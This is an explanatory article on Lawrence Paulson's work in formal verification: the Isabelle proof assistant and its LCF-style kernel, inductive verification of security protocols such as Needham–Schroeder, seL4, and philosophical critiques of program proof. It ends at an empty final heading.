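# Lawrence Paulson on formal verification as grounds for trusting software and AI

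## What does Paulson claim for formal verification, and what is a machine-checked proof?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system is supposed to do. A computer checks each step of the proof. Engineers have applied formal verification to processors, compilers, operating systems and security software. Lawrence Paulson, emeritus professor of computational logic at the University of Cambridge, has worked in the field since 1982 and wrote the original version of Isabelle, a leading program for building such proofs.

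On the front page of his blog, Paulson writes that the formal verification of computer systems "has become practical". He says it plays an "essential role" at technology firms, naming Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. Paulson (2025) predicts in *50 years of proof assistants* that people will come to see more and more software as too important to develop without formal verification, as he thinks they already do with hardware. The list of firms is decent evidence that the method is affordable for some products, but it does not measure how many faults the proofs have prevented.

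Paulson wants proof because failures in computer systems can do serious damage. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) cites the WannaCry attack, which exploited a single defect in Windows and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and the 1994 division error in Intel's Pentium processor, which led to a recall costing $475 million. He blames many such failures on carelessness and calls proof "the ultimate discipline". But he says it is a misconception that proof removes the need for testing. A proof relates a specification to a model of the implementation, and every model leaves something out. For example, it may treat arithmetic as exact or encryption as unbreakable. It takes professional judgement and testing to decide whether the model resembles the real system closely enough.

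### A sorting routine

In *Reasoning About Functional Programs*, a chapter of his textbook *ML for the Working Programmer*, Paulson explains specification with the example of sorting. The output must contain the same elements as the input, in increasing order. This specifies the result but not how to compute it. Both requirements are necessary, because a routine that always returns an empty list would satisfy the ordering requirement, and one that returns its input unchanged would keep all the elements.

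Nipkow (2023), in *Sorting*, a file that comes with Isabelle, proves both halves for several sorting methods. The simplest is insertion sort. To sort a list, set the first element aside, sort the rest, and then insert the first element where it belongs. Given [3, 1, 2], the function sorts [1, 2] and then inserts 3 at the end. The two theorems are one line each:

```
sorted (insort xs)
mset (insort xs) = mset xs
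```

Here `insort` is the sorting function, `xs` is any list, and `mset` gives the multiset of a list, meaning its elements with their repetitions but without their order. Nipkow also proves that two ordered lists with the same multiset must be identical, so these two lines fully determine the output.

Tests cannot establish as much as the theorem does. There are 2^320 possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers, roughly a 2 followed by 96 zeros, and the theorem covers lists of every length. Faults are also spread unevenly across the inputs. A routine that wrongly discards duplicates will pass every test in which the numbers all differ.

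The proof reaches all lists through induction. One shows that the property holds for the empty list, and then that if it holds for a list `xs` it also holds for the list with one more element `x` at the front, written `x # xs`. For the second theorem the argument needs a preliminary fact, or lemma: inserting `x` into a list adds exactly one `x` to its multiset. With `insort1` as the name of the insertion step, the rest is substitution:

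```
mset (insort (x # xs))
  = mset (insort1 x (insort xs))    definition of insort
  = {x} + mset (insort xs)          lemma about insertion
  = {x} + mset xs                   assumption for xs
  = mset (x # xs)                   definition of mset
```

Any list grows from the empty list one element at a time, so the property holds for every list.

These theorems don't cover speed, but Nipkow proves separately that sorting a list of length *n* this way takes at most (*n* + 1)² function calls. The theorems also apply only to a function defined in logic, so a hand-written C version would need its own proof. Isabelle can automatically translate such functions into several programming languages, but Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel noted in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) that nobody had yet verified the translator.

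### Finding a proof and checking one

The sorting proof is easy to find. Others take some invention even when the program is tiny. Paulson's textbook chapter has a function `facti(n, p)` that returns *p* when *n* is 0 and otherwise calls `facti(n − 1, n × p)`. He wants to show that `facti(n, 1)` equals *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Induction on that equation leads nowhere, because the second argument changes at the first recursive call and the assumption covers only the value 1. The remedy is to prove something stronger, that for every *p*,

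facti(*n*, *p*) = *n*! × *p*

and to put *p* = 1 afterwards. The induction step then goes through: facti(*n* + 1, *p*) equals facti(*n*, (*n* + 1) × *p*), which by assumption equals *n*! × (*n* + 1) × *p*, which is (*n* + 1)! × *p*. Someone has to think of the stronger statement. Of a similar step in a proof about Fibonacci numbers, Paulson remarks that no automatic procedure exists for it. Checking the finished argument takes no thought at all.

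In a formal proof, every step applies one of a fixed list of inference rules to axioms or to results already proved. Such proofs are very long. In *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell needed hundreds of pages to get close to proving that 1 + 1 = 2, so a computer has to keep track of the steps. But a computer cannot always find the proof. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide every statement of integer arithmetic, and even simple specifications need arithmetic, functions and sets. In his 2017 survey, Paulson concluded that only interactive methods, in which a person supplies the strategy and the machine fills in the details, were feasible for huge specifications. A proof assistant is a program that supports this way of working. People or other programs use it to build formal proofs, and it checks them.

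### How the kernel works

A proof assistant is software and may have bugs. Isabelle's defence against them comes from Robin Milner, a British computer scientist who built an early proof checker at Stanford in 1972. The checker stored proofs in full and kept running out of memory. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), appeared in 1975 and kept the theorems but discarded the proofs. Nobody could recheck a theorem later, so Milner had to make sure that the system could create theorems only by proving them.

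He did it with an abstract data type, a programming device that hides the internal form of some data and lets the rest of the program reach it only through a fixed set of operations. Paulson and colleagues give the example of a dictionary, where outside code can look up or add entries without touching the structure that holds them. Milner made theorems an abstract type, `thm`, whose predefined values are the axioms and whose operations are the inference rules of the logic. LCF came with its own programming language, ML, whose type checker rejects any code that would make a `thm` in any other way. The part of the program that defines `thm` is called the kernel.

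Under one of the simplest rules, if φ and ψ are theorems, then so is "φ and ψ". The kernel implements this rule as a function called `CONJ`, which takes two values of type `thm` and returns a third. The statement of the new theorem is the conjunction, and its assumptions are those of both premises together. Other rules have conditions, so their functions inspect the premises and signal an error if the form is wrong. A complete logic can need dozens of such functions, and they are the code that has to be right.

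People usually prove things backwards, starting from the goal, and LCF supports this with tactics. A tactic for "φ and ψ" replaces that goal with two smaller ones, φ and ψ. It also returns a piece of code, the validation, which calls `CONJ` once both theorems exist. Tactics are outside the kernel, so a faulty one can waste the user's time but can't make the system accept anything false. Suppose a tactic omits the goal ψ. The user proves φ and the validation runs, but there is no theorem ψ to give to `CONJ`. The run ends in an error, or perhaps in a different theorem from the one the user wanted.

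Users could therefore write whatever automation they liked. In *Memories*, Paulson (2022) recalls that the kernel stopped them from proving 0 = 1 "no matter how hard they tried", though he admits that the formalism included neither 0 nor 1.

Isabelle keeps Milner's design but changes what goes into the kernel. In LCF, a programmer had to code each rule twice, as a kernel function and as a tactic, and could make a mistake each time. Isabelle's kernel implements a general logic of implications, in which the rule above is the statement φ, ψ ⟹ φ ∧ ψ. One mechanism chains these statements together and can use them forwards or backwards. Developers can define various logics on this base. By far the most used is higher-order logic, which has types and allows statements about all functions or all sets. Isabelle with this logic is called Isabelle/HOL.

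The same boundary applies to Sledgehammer, the Isabelle tool that sends a goal to several automatic theorem provers. These provers are large, intricate programs, and Isabelle does not accept their results unchecked. According to the University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL*, any search tool in an LCF-style system must convert whatever proof it finds into basic inferences for the kernel to check.

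### When nobody trusts the author

Only the kernel can produce theorems, so a theorem's validity doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, and a reader who doesn't trust the author can rely on the kernel instead. The author may be a careless student, a contractor with a deadline or a language model. Paulson's *AI and Isabelle* describes a project in which Josef Urban used ChatGPT and Claude to formalise much of a topology textbook.

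Paulson (2022) concedes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that users must still trust the kernel. The rival approach, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, stores the complete low-level proof so that a small independent program can check it again. Sceptics can write that program themselves. An LCF-style system doesn't store the full proof, which saves a great deal of memory. This saving still matters because proofs have grown about as fast as computer memory has.

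Neither approach guarantees that the theorem proved is the one the reader needs. A contractor who promised a verified sorting routine could deliver only a proof of `sorted (f xs)`, which the kernel would correctly accept even if `f` always returned an empty list. Paulson treats this as the most important worry that remains after a proof has passed, because "the proofs mean nothing" if the definitions or the statement are wrong. He also imagines a contractor who cuts corners and hides it by tampering with how the system displays formulas, so that readers see a different statement from the one proved. He thinks building a proof assistant to withstand such an enemy "smacks of paranoia".

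Paulson's own remedy is that a proof script should be legible, setting out its intermediate claims plainly enough for a mathematician to follow the argument without trusting any computer. Isabelle's structured proof language, Isar, makes such scripts possible. Paulson argues that a legible proof can even expose a bad definition, because the steps will not go as a reader expects. This is plausible, but it depends on someone reading the proof, which the kernel cannot enforce.

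### Paulson's own part

Paulson studied mathematics at Caltech, where he attended de Bruijn's lectures on formalised mathematics, and earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981. The next year he joined Milner and Mike Gordon's LCF project at Cambridge. He rebuilt Edinburgh LCF with a fuller logic and a much faster ML, and much of his code went into HOL, which Gordon used to verify hardware.

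Paulson began Isabelle in 1986 and, according to his curriculum vitae, was its only developer for years. From 1990 Tobias Nipkow and colleagues in Munich took on a growing share of the work. Paulson's research group developed Sledgehammer. In the 1990s he devised a method for verifying cryptographic protocols, the message exchanges that secure internet connections. He also formalised some difficult mathematics, including Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and later led ALEXANDRIA, a six-year, €2.4 million project on using Isabelle in mathematical research. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2017, and he became emeritus in 2024.

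Verified software is largely missing from that list. In *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, an October 2022 blog post, Paulson wrote, "I have never verified code". He made the remark in passing while explaining that protocols appeal to him because, at a high enough level, they are abstract programs and he never has to think about bits. He had verified algorithms. In the 1980s he proved the correctness of unification, a method for matching formulas, in a development with 36 inductions. But that proof, like the sorting example, was about functions in a logic. Paulson and colleagues similarly describe Isabelle as not directly concerned with code in a programming language, though it can support work on such code.

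Paulson argues that verified software is practical, and his evidence is mostly other people's work. The landmarks in his 2025 history include the C compiler CompCert, the operating system kernel seL4, and the ARM6 processor, which Gordon verified with Anthony Fox and Graham Birtwistle. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, which Paulson helped develop.

Since 2022 Paulson has added one large exception, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart on Amazon's servers. In the 2025 history he discloses that he has been working on it with Amazon Web Services, and he admits to being biased about its importance. The engine is production code written in the programming language Rust. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, a 2026 Amazon article, the team embedded a significant fragment of Rust in Isabelle and built a specialised logic for programs that share resources so that they could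 reason about the code. In *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), Hanno Becker, Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs, which cover the engine's core operations but not yet all of its functions. Paulson is one of the paper's eleven authors.

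## How did Paulson prove security protocols correct, and what did the proofs leave out?

A security protocol is a sequence of messages that computers use to establish who they are talking to, or to agree on a secret key, over a network that an enemy may control. Some protocols have only two or three messages, yet designers often get them wrong because an enemy can recombine pieces of old messages in a vast number of ways. According to Paulson's project page at the University of Cambridge, *Verifying Security Protocols Using Isabelle*, verifying these protocols was still an open problem in 1996, and progress had stalled.

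*The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* (Paulson, 1998) describes two approaches that researchers were then using. In state exploration, a computer searches every state that a small model of the protocol can reach. This method finds attacks quickly, but the model must be drastically simplified to keep the number of states down. Belief logics have rules for what a participant may infer from each message. The first, BAN logic, is named after Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham. Its proofs were short and exposed some flaws, but they missed others, including one in Needham's own protocol.

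### Lowe's attack

Needham and Michael Schroeder published their public-key protocol in 1978. Four of its seven messages only fetch public keys, so most analyses assume that everyone has the keys already and study the other three:

```
1.  Alice → Bob:   {Na, Alice}Kb
2.  Bob → Alice:   {Na, Nb}Ka
3.  Alice → Bob:   {Nb}Kb
```

Here `{X}Kb` means X encrypted with Bob's public key. Anyone can encrypt with that key, but only Bob can decrypt the result. `Na` and `Nb` are nonces, fresh random numbers that Alice and Bob each use once. Only Bob can extract `Na` from message 1, so when it comes back in message 2, Alice concludes that Bob is present. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when `Nb` comes back in message 3.

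Bob can be wrong. Gavin Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how a dishonest user, here called Charlie, can pose as Alice. Charlie waits for Alice to contact him and runs the protocol with Bob at the same time:

```
1.   Alice → Charlie:            {Na, Alice}Kc
1′.  Charlie, as Alice → Bob:    {Na, Alice}Kb
2′.  Bob → Charlie, as Alice:    {Na, Nb}Ka
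2.   Charlie → Alice:            {Na, Nb}Ka
3.   Alice → Charlie:            {Nb}Kc
3′.  Charlie, as Alice → Bob:    {Nb}Kb
```

Charlie decrypts Alice's opening message and re-encrypts its contents for Bob. He cannot read Bob's reply, so he passes it on unchanged to Alice, who takes it for the reply she expects from Charlie. She decrypts it and sends him `Nb`, which he returns to Bob. Charlie now knows both nonces, but Bob believes that only he and Alice know them. If Bob is a bank that accepts the nonces as proof of identity, Charlie can order it to move £1,000 out of Alice's account.

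Lowe's correction adds one name. Bob's reply becomes `{Na, Nb, Bob}Ka`, and Alice, who is expecting Charlie's name there, rejects it.

In 1995 Lowe could only conjecture that the corrected protocol was safe. A year later, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, he checked it with FDR, a state-exploration tool. His model had one initiator and one responder, each with a single nonce, and FDR found no attack. He then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one. Paulson's method covers any number of participants and protocol runs from the start, and Isabelle checks the whole argument.

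### Protocols as sets of traces

Paulson describes a protocol by its traces. A trace is a list of events in one possible history of the network, and most events have the form `Says A B X`, meaning that A sends message X to B. Five rules generate all the traces of the original Needham–Schroeder protocol:

- **Nil:** The empty list is a trace.
- **NS1:** Any agent A may add a message `{Na, A}Kb` to another agent B, if `Na` has never appeared before.
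- **NS2:** If the trace has a message `{Na, A}Kb` addressed to B, then B may send A the reply `{Na, Nb}Ka`, with a fresh `Nb`.
- **NS3:** If A has sent `{Na, A}Kb` to B, and the trace has a message `{Na, Nb}Ka` addressed to A, then A may send B `{Nb}Kb`.
- **Fake:** The spy may send anyone any message that he is able to construct.

The set of traces is the least set closed under these rules, so it contains exactly what the rules generate. Induction therefore works for traces much as it does for lists in the sorting proof. A property holds of every trace if it holds of the empty trace and every other rule preserves it.

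The rules never force an agent to act. An agent may answer an old message, answer it ten times or ignore it, and ignoring it covers the cases where a message is lost or a machine crashes. A protocol that is safe under these rules stays safe when an implementer adds time limits. The rules also never let B check who really sent a message, because B has no way of knowing.

The spy follows what researchers call the Dolev–Yao model. He sees all traffic and can block or redirect it. He is also a registered user, and he holds the private keys of an unspecified set of compromised agents, `bad`. But he can't break encryption or guess nonces. Let H be his initial knowledge together with all the messages sent so far. Three operators define what he can do with it:

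- `parts H` contains every component of every message, including the contents of encrypted ones, whether or not anyone has the key.
- `analz H` contains only what the spy can extract with keys that he has or can obtain from H.
- `synth H` contains every message he can build from the items in H by joining, hashing and encrypting them. He may add agents' names and guessable numbers, but no new nonces or keys.

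The spy takes old messages apart and builds new ones from the pieces, so the Fake rule lets him send anything in `synth (analz H)`. Lowe's attack shows the difference between the operators. Once Alice has written to Charlie, `Na` is in `analz H`, because the spy has Charlie's private key. Anyone can use Bob's public key, so `{Na, Alice}Kb` is in `synth (analz H)` and the spy can send it. Bob's reply adds `Nb` to `parts H`, but `Nb` enters `analz H` only when Alice sends it to Charlie.

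Many protocols also distribute session keys, temporary keys for encrypting one conversation. For most of these, Paulson adds a rule named Oops, which gives the spy a session key. He can then ask whether losing one key exposes others. Needham–Schroeder distributes no session keys and has no Oops rule.

### Alice's nonce and Bob's nonce

The main theorem for Alice concerns the secrecy of her nonce. For every trace `evs`,

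```
Says A B {Na, A}Kb ∈ set evs,   A ∉ bad,   B ∉ bad
    ⟹   Na ∉ analz (spies evs)
```

where `set evs` is the set of events in the trace and `spies evs` is Paulson's formal version of H. In words, if Alice has sent `Na` to Bob and neither of them is compromised, the spy never learns it. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, II*, prints a short proof for the corrected protocol, and the same argument works for the original. It has one case for each rule.

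The empty trace contains no message from Alice, so there is nothing to prove. Under Fake, the spy sends something built from items he already has, so he learns no new nonces when it joins the traffic. Under NS1, either the new message is Alice's own, which the spy cannot open without Bob's private key, or it carries a different, fresh nonce.

Under NS2, an agent copies a nonce from a message 1 and encrypts it for whoever that message names. The spy could learn `Na` this way if a message 1 contained `Na` and named a compromised agent. One lemma rules this out by showing that, while `Na` is secret, every message 1 containing it involves the same two agents, so the name must be Alice's. Under NS3, an agent sends the second nonce from a message 2, possibly to an accomplice of the spy. That nonce cannot be `Na`, because another lemma shows that a secret `Na` is never also used as somebody's `Nb`.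 Both lemmas assume that `Na` is still secret, which the induction hypothesis guarantees for the trace so far.

The secrecy of `Na` gives Alice her authentication guarantee. The spy could not have composed a reply containing `Na`, so the reply came from Bob. Paulson proved the five theorems leading to this result with 27 Isabelle commands, which ran in ten seconds.

Most of these proofs carry over to Bob with small changes, but the proof that `Nb` stays secret does not. In the NS3 case, Isabelle leaves a goal that Paulson cannot prove. Alice has started a run with a compromised agent C, Bob has sent her `{Na, Nb}Ka`, and she is about to send `{Nb}Kc`. To finish the proof, Paulson would have to show that these circumstances contradict each other, but they can all occur together, in Lowe's attack. Paulson admits that such leftover goals can be hard to interpret, since they may only mean that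 the proof needs another lemma. He recognised the attack easily here, but Lowe had already published it.

Paulson can still prove a weaker property of the original protocol. If Bob gets `Nb` back, then Alice sent it to someone, so she is present, though she may not be talking to Bob.

In the corrected version, the same case leads to a contradiction. Alice would send `Nb` to C only after receiving `{Na, Nb, C}Ka`, and Bob has sent `{Na, Nb, B}Ka`. A secret `Nb` determines everything else in its message, so B and C must be the same agent, which is impossible because C is compromised and B is not.

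### Results and costs

Paulson analysed Needham–Schroeder in 30 hours, including the time he spent extending the model to public keys. He also found a new attack on a variant of the Otway–Rees protocol that Burrows, Abadi and Needham had suggested. In Otway–Rees, Alice and Bob each share a long-term key with a server, which issues them a session key. The variant leaves Bob's nonce unencrypted in the request to the server.

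In Paulson's attack, Charlie intercepts a request from Alice to Bob and notes her nonce. He then opens a separate run with Alice under his own name, which leads her to ask the server for a key to share with him. Charlie replaces the nonce in that request with the one he noted. The server returns a key for Alice and Charlie, packaged with the old nonce, and Charlie, posing as Bob, sends the package to Alice. She recognises her nonce and accepts the key for talking to Bob, although Charlie knows it. Unknown to Paulson, Wenbo Mao and Colin Boyd had already found a different attack on the same variant. Paulson considers his own more serious because the server could detect a repeated nonce in theirs.

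One of Paulson's main theorems also holds for the flawed variant. The theorem is that if the server issues a key to two honest agents, the spy never gets it. But Alice can't use this to tell whether the key she has received is the one meant for her and Bob. Paulson calls the theorem "worthless on its own" and concludes that a protocol needs a separate guarantee for each participant, with conditions that the participant can check.

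Paulson's largest solo example was TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. His *Inductive Analysis of the Internet Protocol TLS*, published in 1999, reports six weeks of work and a proof script that ran in 150 seconds. He spent two of those weeks extracting an abstract message exchange from the official specification. The model has fifteen rules, compared with six or seven for simpler protocols. It omits message formats, particular ciphers and the option of agreeing on a secret by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, so the proofs do not apply to that option.

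Paulson found no attacks on TLS. He proved that an honest client and server can agree on secret keys, and that they can safely resume a session even if the spy has obtained earlier session keys from it. One failed proof exposed a mistake in his own model, which let the spy send a confirmation by replaying a message he could not read. Paulson recommended that certifiers require this kind of analysis for protocols in critical applications.

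By comparison, another team's state-exploration tool ran for eight hours on a simplified predecessor of TLS, with two clients and one server, and found no attack. Paulson's theorems hold for any number of clients and servers. But his working times are those of the person who wrote Isabelle, and he doubts that other proof assistants have enough automation to reproduce the technique. Even he had trouble with SET, a protocol for card payments whose documentation ran to 1,000 pages. In his 2003 slides, *Seven Years of Verifying Security Protocols*, he called it "the upper limit of realistic verification".

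### What the proofs leave out

All of these guarantees are safety properties, meaning that nothing bad happens in any trace. The spy can block every message, so Paulson cannot prove that a run will ever finish. If the message formats in the model do not fit together, the protocol can never run, but every safety theorem is still trivially true, so the mistake is easy to miss. Paulson therefore starts by proving that at least one trace reaches the last message.

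The model also omits implementation details, and Paulson points out that many implementations of TLS were broken even though he had proved the abstract protocol correct. He also assumes that nobody can read or alter an encrypted message without the key. In the TLS paper he explains that verifiers make such assumptions "not because they are true" but because cryptographers are responsible for making them true.

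A recursive authentication protocol designed by John Bull is an example of what can go wrong with this division of labour. In a chain of any length, A contacts B, B contacts C and so on until someone contacts a server, which then issues a session key to each neighbouring pair. In *Mechanized Proofs for a Recursive Authentication Protocol*, Paulson (1997) verified the protocol for any number of agents. Along the way he fixed a flaw that let an intruder swap an agent's two keys, and the designers accepted the change.

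To get around American export controls, Bull's design used no conventional encryption. The server hid each key by combining it with a random-looking hash value through exclusive-or (⊕), an operation on bits that undoes itself when applied twice. Paulson thought this feature "rather silly" and had no means of reasoning about it, so he modelled ideal encryption instead. Exclusive-or with a random value hides a key perfectly well if the value is used only once. But the server used B's hash value *h* for both of B's keys, and anyone listening could combine the two results:

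(Kab ⊕ *h*) ⊕ (Kbc ⊕ *h*) = Kab ⊕ Kbc

The hash value cancels out, so C, who legitimately knows Kbc, can compute Kab, the key that A and B share. In a longer chain, each known key reveals the next, through to the end. Ryan and Schneider (1998) published the flaw in *An attack on a recursive authentication protocol. A cautionary tale*. Paulson's theorem was still true of the protocol he had modelled, but that protocol differed from the one its designers had written. He called the attack "a sobering reminder of the limitations of formal methods" and proposed verifying messages and cryptographic algorithms separately, at different levels of detail.

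Others have since closed that gap for at least one protocol. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved that the Needham–Schroeder protocol with Lowe's correction resists active attacks when implementers use standard, provably secure cryptographic algorithms in place of ideal encryption.

Needham objected to the choice of attacker. Paulson, who knew him, recalls that he was "jolly annoyed" by Lowe's attack. The 1978 paper assumes an intruder who controls the network, but offers its service to principals "that choose to communicate securely". Lowe's attack needs a dishonest registered user, whom the quoted wording excludes. Paulson now accepts that the protocol met its own stated criteria, and concludes that verification is meaningless unless people state explicitly what they want to prove.

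In 1998 Paulson had been less sympathetic. He considered the argument that anyone careless enough to talk to an enemy deserves no guarantees, and replied that the person who suffers is Bob. Bob's security depends on Alice being not only honest but also careful about whom else she contacts. She could even be talking to an honest agent whose key had been stolen. Needham was right about what his paper promised, but Paulson's reply is a good reason to want the stronger guarantee on an open network, especially when it requires only one extra name.

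### Automatic tools

Paulson no longer recommends his method for routine use. In 2022 he wrote that his proofs are "too labour intensive" and that people now verify protocols almost exclusively with fully automatic techniques. Tamarin, for example, takes a description of a protocol and tries to prove each desired property or find a counterexample.

Thomas Leonard, who is not a cryptographer, tested Tamarin on old textbook protocols in a 2025 blog post, *Trying Tamarin on Applied Cryptography*. Tamarin could usually settle a property by itself in about a second. Sometimes it looped until he supplied a hint or an extra lemma, so "fully automatic" is a slight exaggeration. In one protocol, Alice signs an encrypted session key, and Tamarin found that an attacker could replace her signature with his own. Leonard put Alice's name inside the encrypted part, much as Lowe had done with Bob's, and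 Tamarin then reported no problems. He still wouldn't be confident that he had designed a secure protocol, because Tamarin's built-in encryption is also idealised and he found it hard to know what it assumes.

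## Can a proof make a real system trustworthy?

Leonard's worry about Tamarin's assumptions applies to every verified system. A proof can be correct and still give people little reason to trust the system it describes. Critics have argued this since the 1970s, before Isabelle existed, and Paulson has replied to them at length on his blog.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process rather than by checking formal deductions. Someone with a new proof explains it to colleagues and sends it to referees. If it survives, other people restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Confidence in the proof grows throughout this process, which also exposes mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven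 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

They thought program proofs could never go through such a process because the proofs are "long and involved but shallow". They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the 20,000 lines, so the programmer has to take the message on faith. Nobody will reuse the proof for another program either, and a small change to the code may mean starting the proof again.

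They also objected that what people want from a program is informal, so somebody has to turn it into a formal specification, and no proof covers that step. They added that a specification is a real check on a program only if people write the two independently, whereas developers usually revise each to fit the other.

In a March 2025 blog post, Paulson replied by citing what people have achieved since: formalised mathematics, proofs about hardware, and the operating system kernel seL4. He granted that the step from an informal need to a formal specification is informal. He also agreed that a good proof should be readable, and he now demands this of proofs written by AI.

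seL4 is the best test of the 1979 argument among his examples because it is working software. It is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4* how they verified its 8,700 lines of C in Isabelle/HOL. They used three descriptions of the system: an abstract specification that gives the effect of each request a program can make, an executable specification that adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code itself. They proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one, meaning that it behaves only in ways the abstract one allows. They also proved that the C code refines the executable specification, and therefore the abstract one too. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop, whatever other programs do.

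The proof runs to 200,000 lines of Isabelle script and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries. De Millo and colleagues were right about the length, since there are about 23 lines of script for each line of C and few people will ever read them. The proof was still useful, because verification uncovered 144 defects in the code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and work on a version for another processor had found before verification began in earnest. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they could often crash the system or open a security hole. Isabelle checks the 200,000 lines, so people can concentrate on the abstract specification, which is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation.

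The prediction about changes was half right. Klein and colleagues found that local optimisations took little effort to re-verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week of proof work. But adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months of design and coding, and then one and a half to two person-years of re-verification, about a third of the effort the team had already spent on verification.

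seL4 also bears out the objection about independence. While proving the first refinement theorem, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these dealt with bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made verification easier. The theorem is no less true for that. But the specification was not a fixed standard that the design had to meet, so people still need to read the final version and judge whether it describes the system they want.

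In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) looked back on the paper with mixed feelings. One of the points he still defended is the one Paulson grants: "Who proves that the specification is correct?"

### Theorems and machines

The philosopher James Fetzer agreed with the 1979 paper's conclusion but rejected its argument. In *Program verification* (1988), he distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, and people can prove theorems about it. A program in a computer's memory is a physical thing that causes other physical things to happen, so people can learn what it does only from experience, which is always uncertain. He concluded that a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

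In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, several computer scientists protested that Fetzer had misrepresented their field, which they said had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. But Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had expressed the view Fetzer criticized. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), quotes Hoare as writing that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning", a claim that is true only of an ideal machine.

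In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, another post from March 2025, Paulson answers that the argument works only against someone who would abandon testing altogether. Physicists also prove theorems about imperfect models. Newton's laws fail for electrons and black holes but are accurate enough to land a man on the moon. Programmers normally assume that the compiler, operating system and hardware all work. Paulson accepts that somebody has to deal with each of these assumptions, though not necessarily by proof.

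Barwise had defended verification in much the same way. He thought models of computers were better than most models in applied mathematics because people know how the machines work. He saw a danger in forgetting that the model and the machine are different. The difference mattered for Bull's recursive protocol, which Paulson proved correct assuming ideal encryption and others then broke.

Testing alone does not answer Fetzer either, because a fault may appear only on a few rare inputs, as in the sorting example. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode "if exactly 26 leaves happened to blow underneath it".

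He asked Gerwin Klein, the seL4 paper's first author, what the developers of a fully verified kernel still test. Klein listed:

- code inside the kernel whose correctness the proof assumes
- configurations of the kernel that nobody has verified
- verified code, to confirm that the interface is what people intended
- the speed and timing of verified code
- the kernel in combination with various libraries and frameworks

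The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, assembly code, hardware, cache management and about 1,200 lines of startup code were correct. Klein and colleagues explain that they left these out to make the most of limited resources, and that other teams had already verified a C compiler and code for switching between tasks. More work can therefore shorten this list, but Fetzer was right that it cannot remove the assumption that a physical chip behaves like its model. A proof also cannot replace tests of whether the interface is what people intended.

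### Wrong statements and faulty checkers

Errors can also occur within the logic, before anyone builds a machine. Paulson gives examples in his January 2026 blog post *Broken proofs and broken provers*.

One development rested on the assumption "for all z, z is not 0". Taking z to be 0 gives the contradiction that 0 is not 0, and anything follows from a contradiction, so every theorem that depended on the assumption was worthless, even though it was correctly proved. Such a mistake is easy to make because, in symbols, a sensible statement and a useless one can differ only in the position of a bracket. "For every z, if z is not 0, then z has property P" is a sensible statement about non-zero numbers, but "If every z is not 0, then every z has property P" is true whatever P is, because its condition never holds.

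A wrong definition does similar damage but is harder to notice, as in the contractor's theorem about a routine that always returns an empty list. One defence is to prove that the model allows something that should be possible, as Paulson did when he showed that each protocol model had a trace reaching the last message. Such a proof would expose an impossible assumption, but not every bad definition.

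The same post covers faults in Isabelle itself, from 2005, 2015 and 2025. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu explain the 2015 fault in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*. Isabelle/HOL lets users declare a constant first and define it later, separately for each type of value. It used to accept the following steps:

1. Declare a constant `c` and leave its value open.
2. Define a new type `τ` with the elements True and `c`, where `c` is a truth value.
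3. Define this `c` as the statement that the elements of `τ` are not all equal.

Suppose `c` is true. Then `τ` has only one element, so all its elements are equal, which makes `c` false. Suppose instead that `c` is false. Then `τ` has two different elements, which makes `c` true. Either case gives a contradiction, from which a user could prove anything. The type and the constant depend on each other, but Isabelle did not detect the circularity. The fault was in the check on definitions, not in the rules of inference, and users have to trust both.

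A sound kernel, with sound checks on definitions, prevents this kind of fault, but it does not prevent impossible assumptions or wrong definitions, because every step of the proof is still valid. In a discussion on the Isabelle mailing list with Matthias Schmalz and others, Paulson wrote that he had "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs", but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

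In a 2018 online debate, *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, Paulson said that developers take soundness bugs very seriously. Another participant objected, taking him to mean that users should be responsible for their own definitions, and compared this to telling users of the proof assistant HOL Light not to exploit its known bugs. Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's main developers, had been blunter in a 2016 message. He wrote that no prover of this family had ever been "100% correct" and that anyone whose work depends on that assumption should rethink it. Ken Kubota quoted the message in order to dispute it.

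Paulson's experience is reassuring for ordinary users, who are unlikely to write the circular definitions above by accident. But his experience is with people who wanted their theorems to be true, so it provides little evidence about an author who only wants the system to accept a proof.

### Where the bugs are

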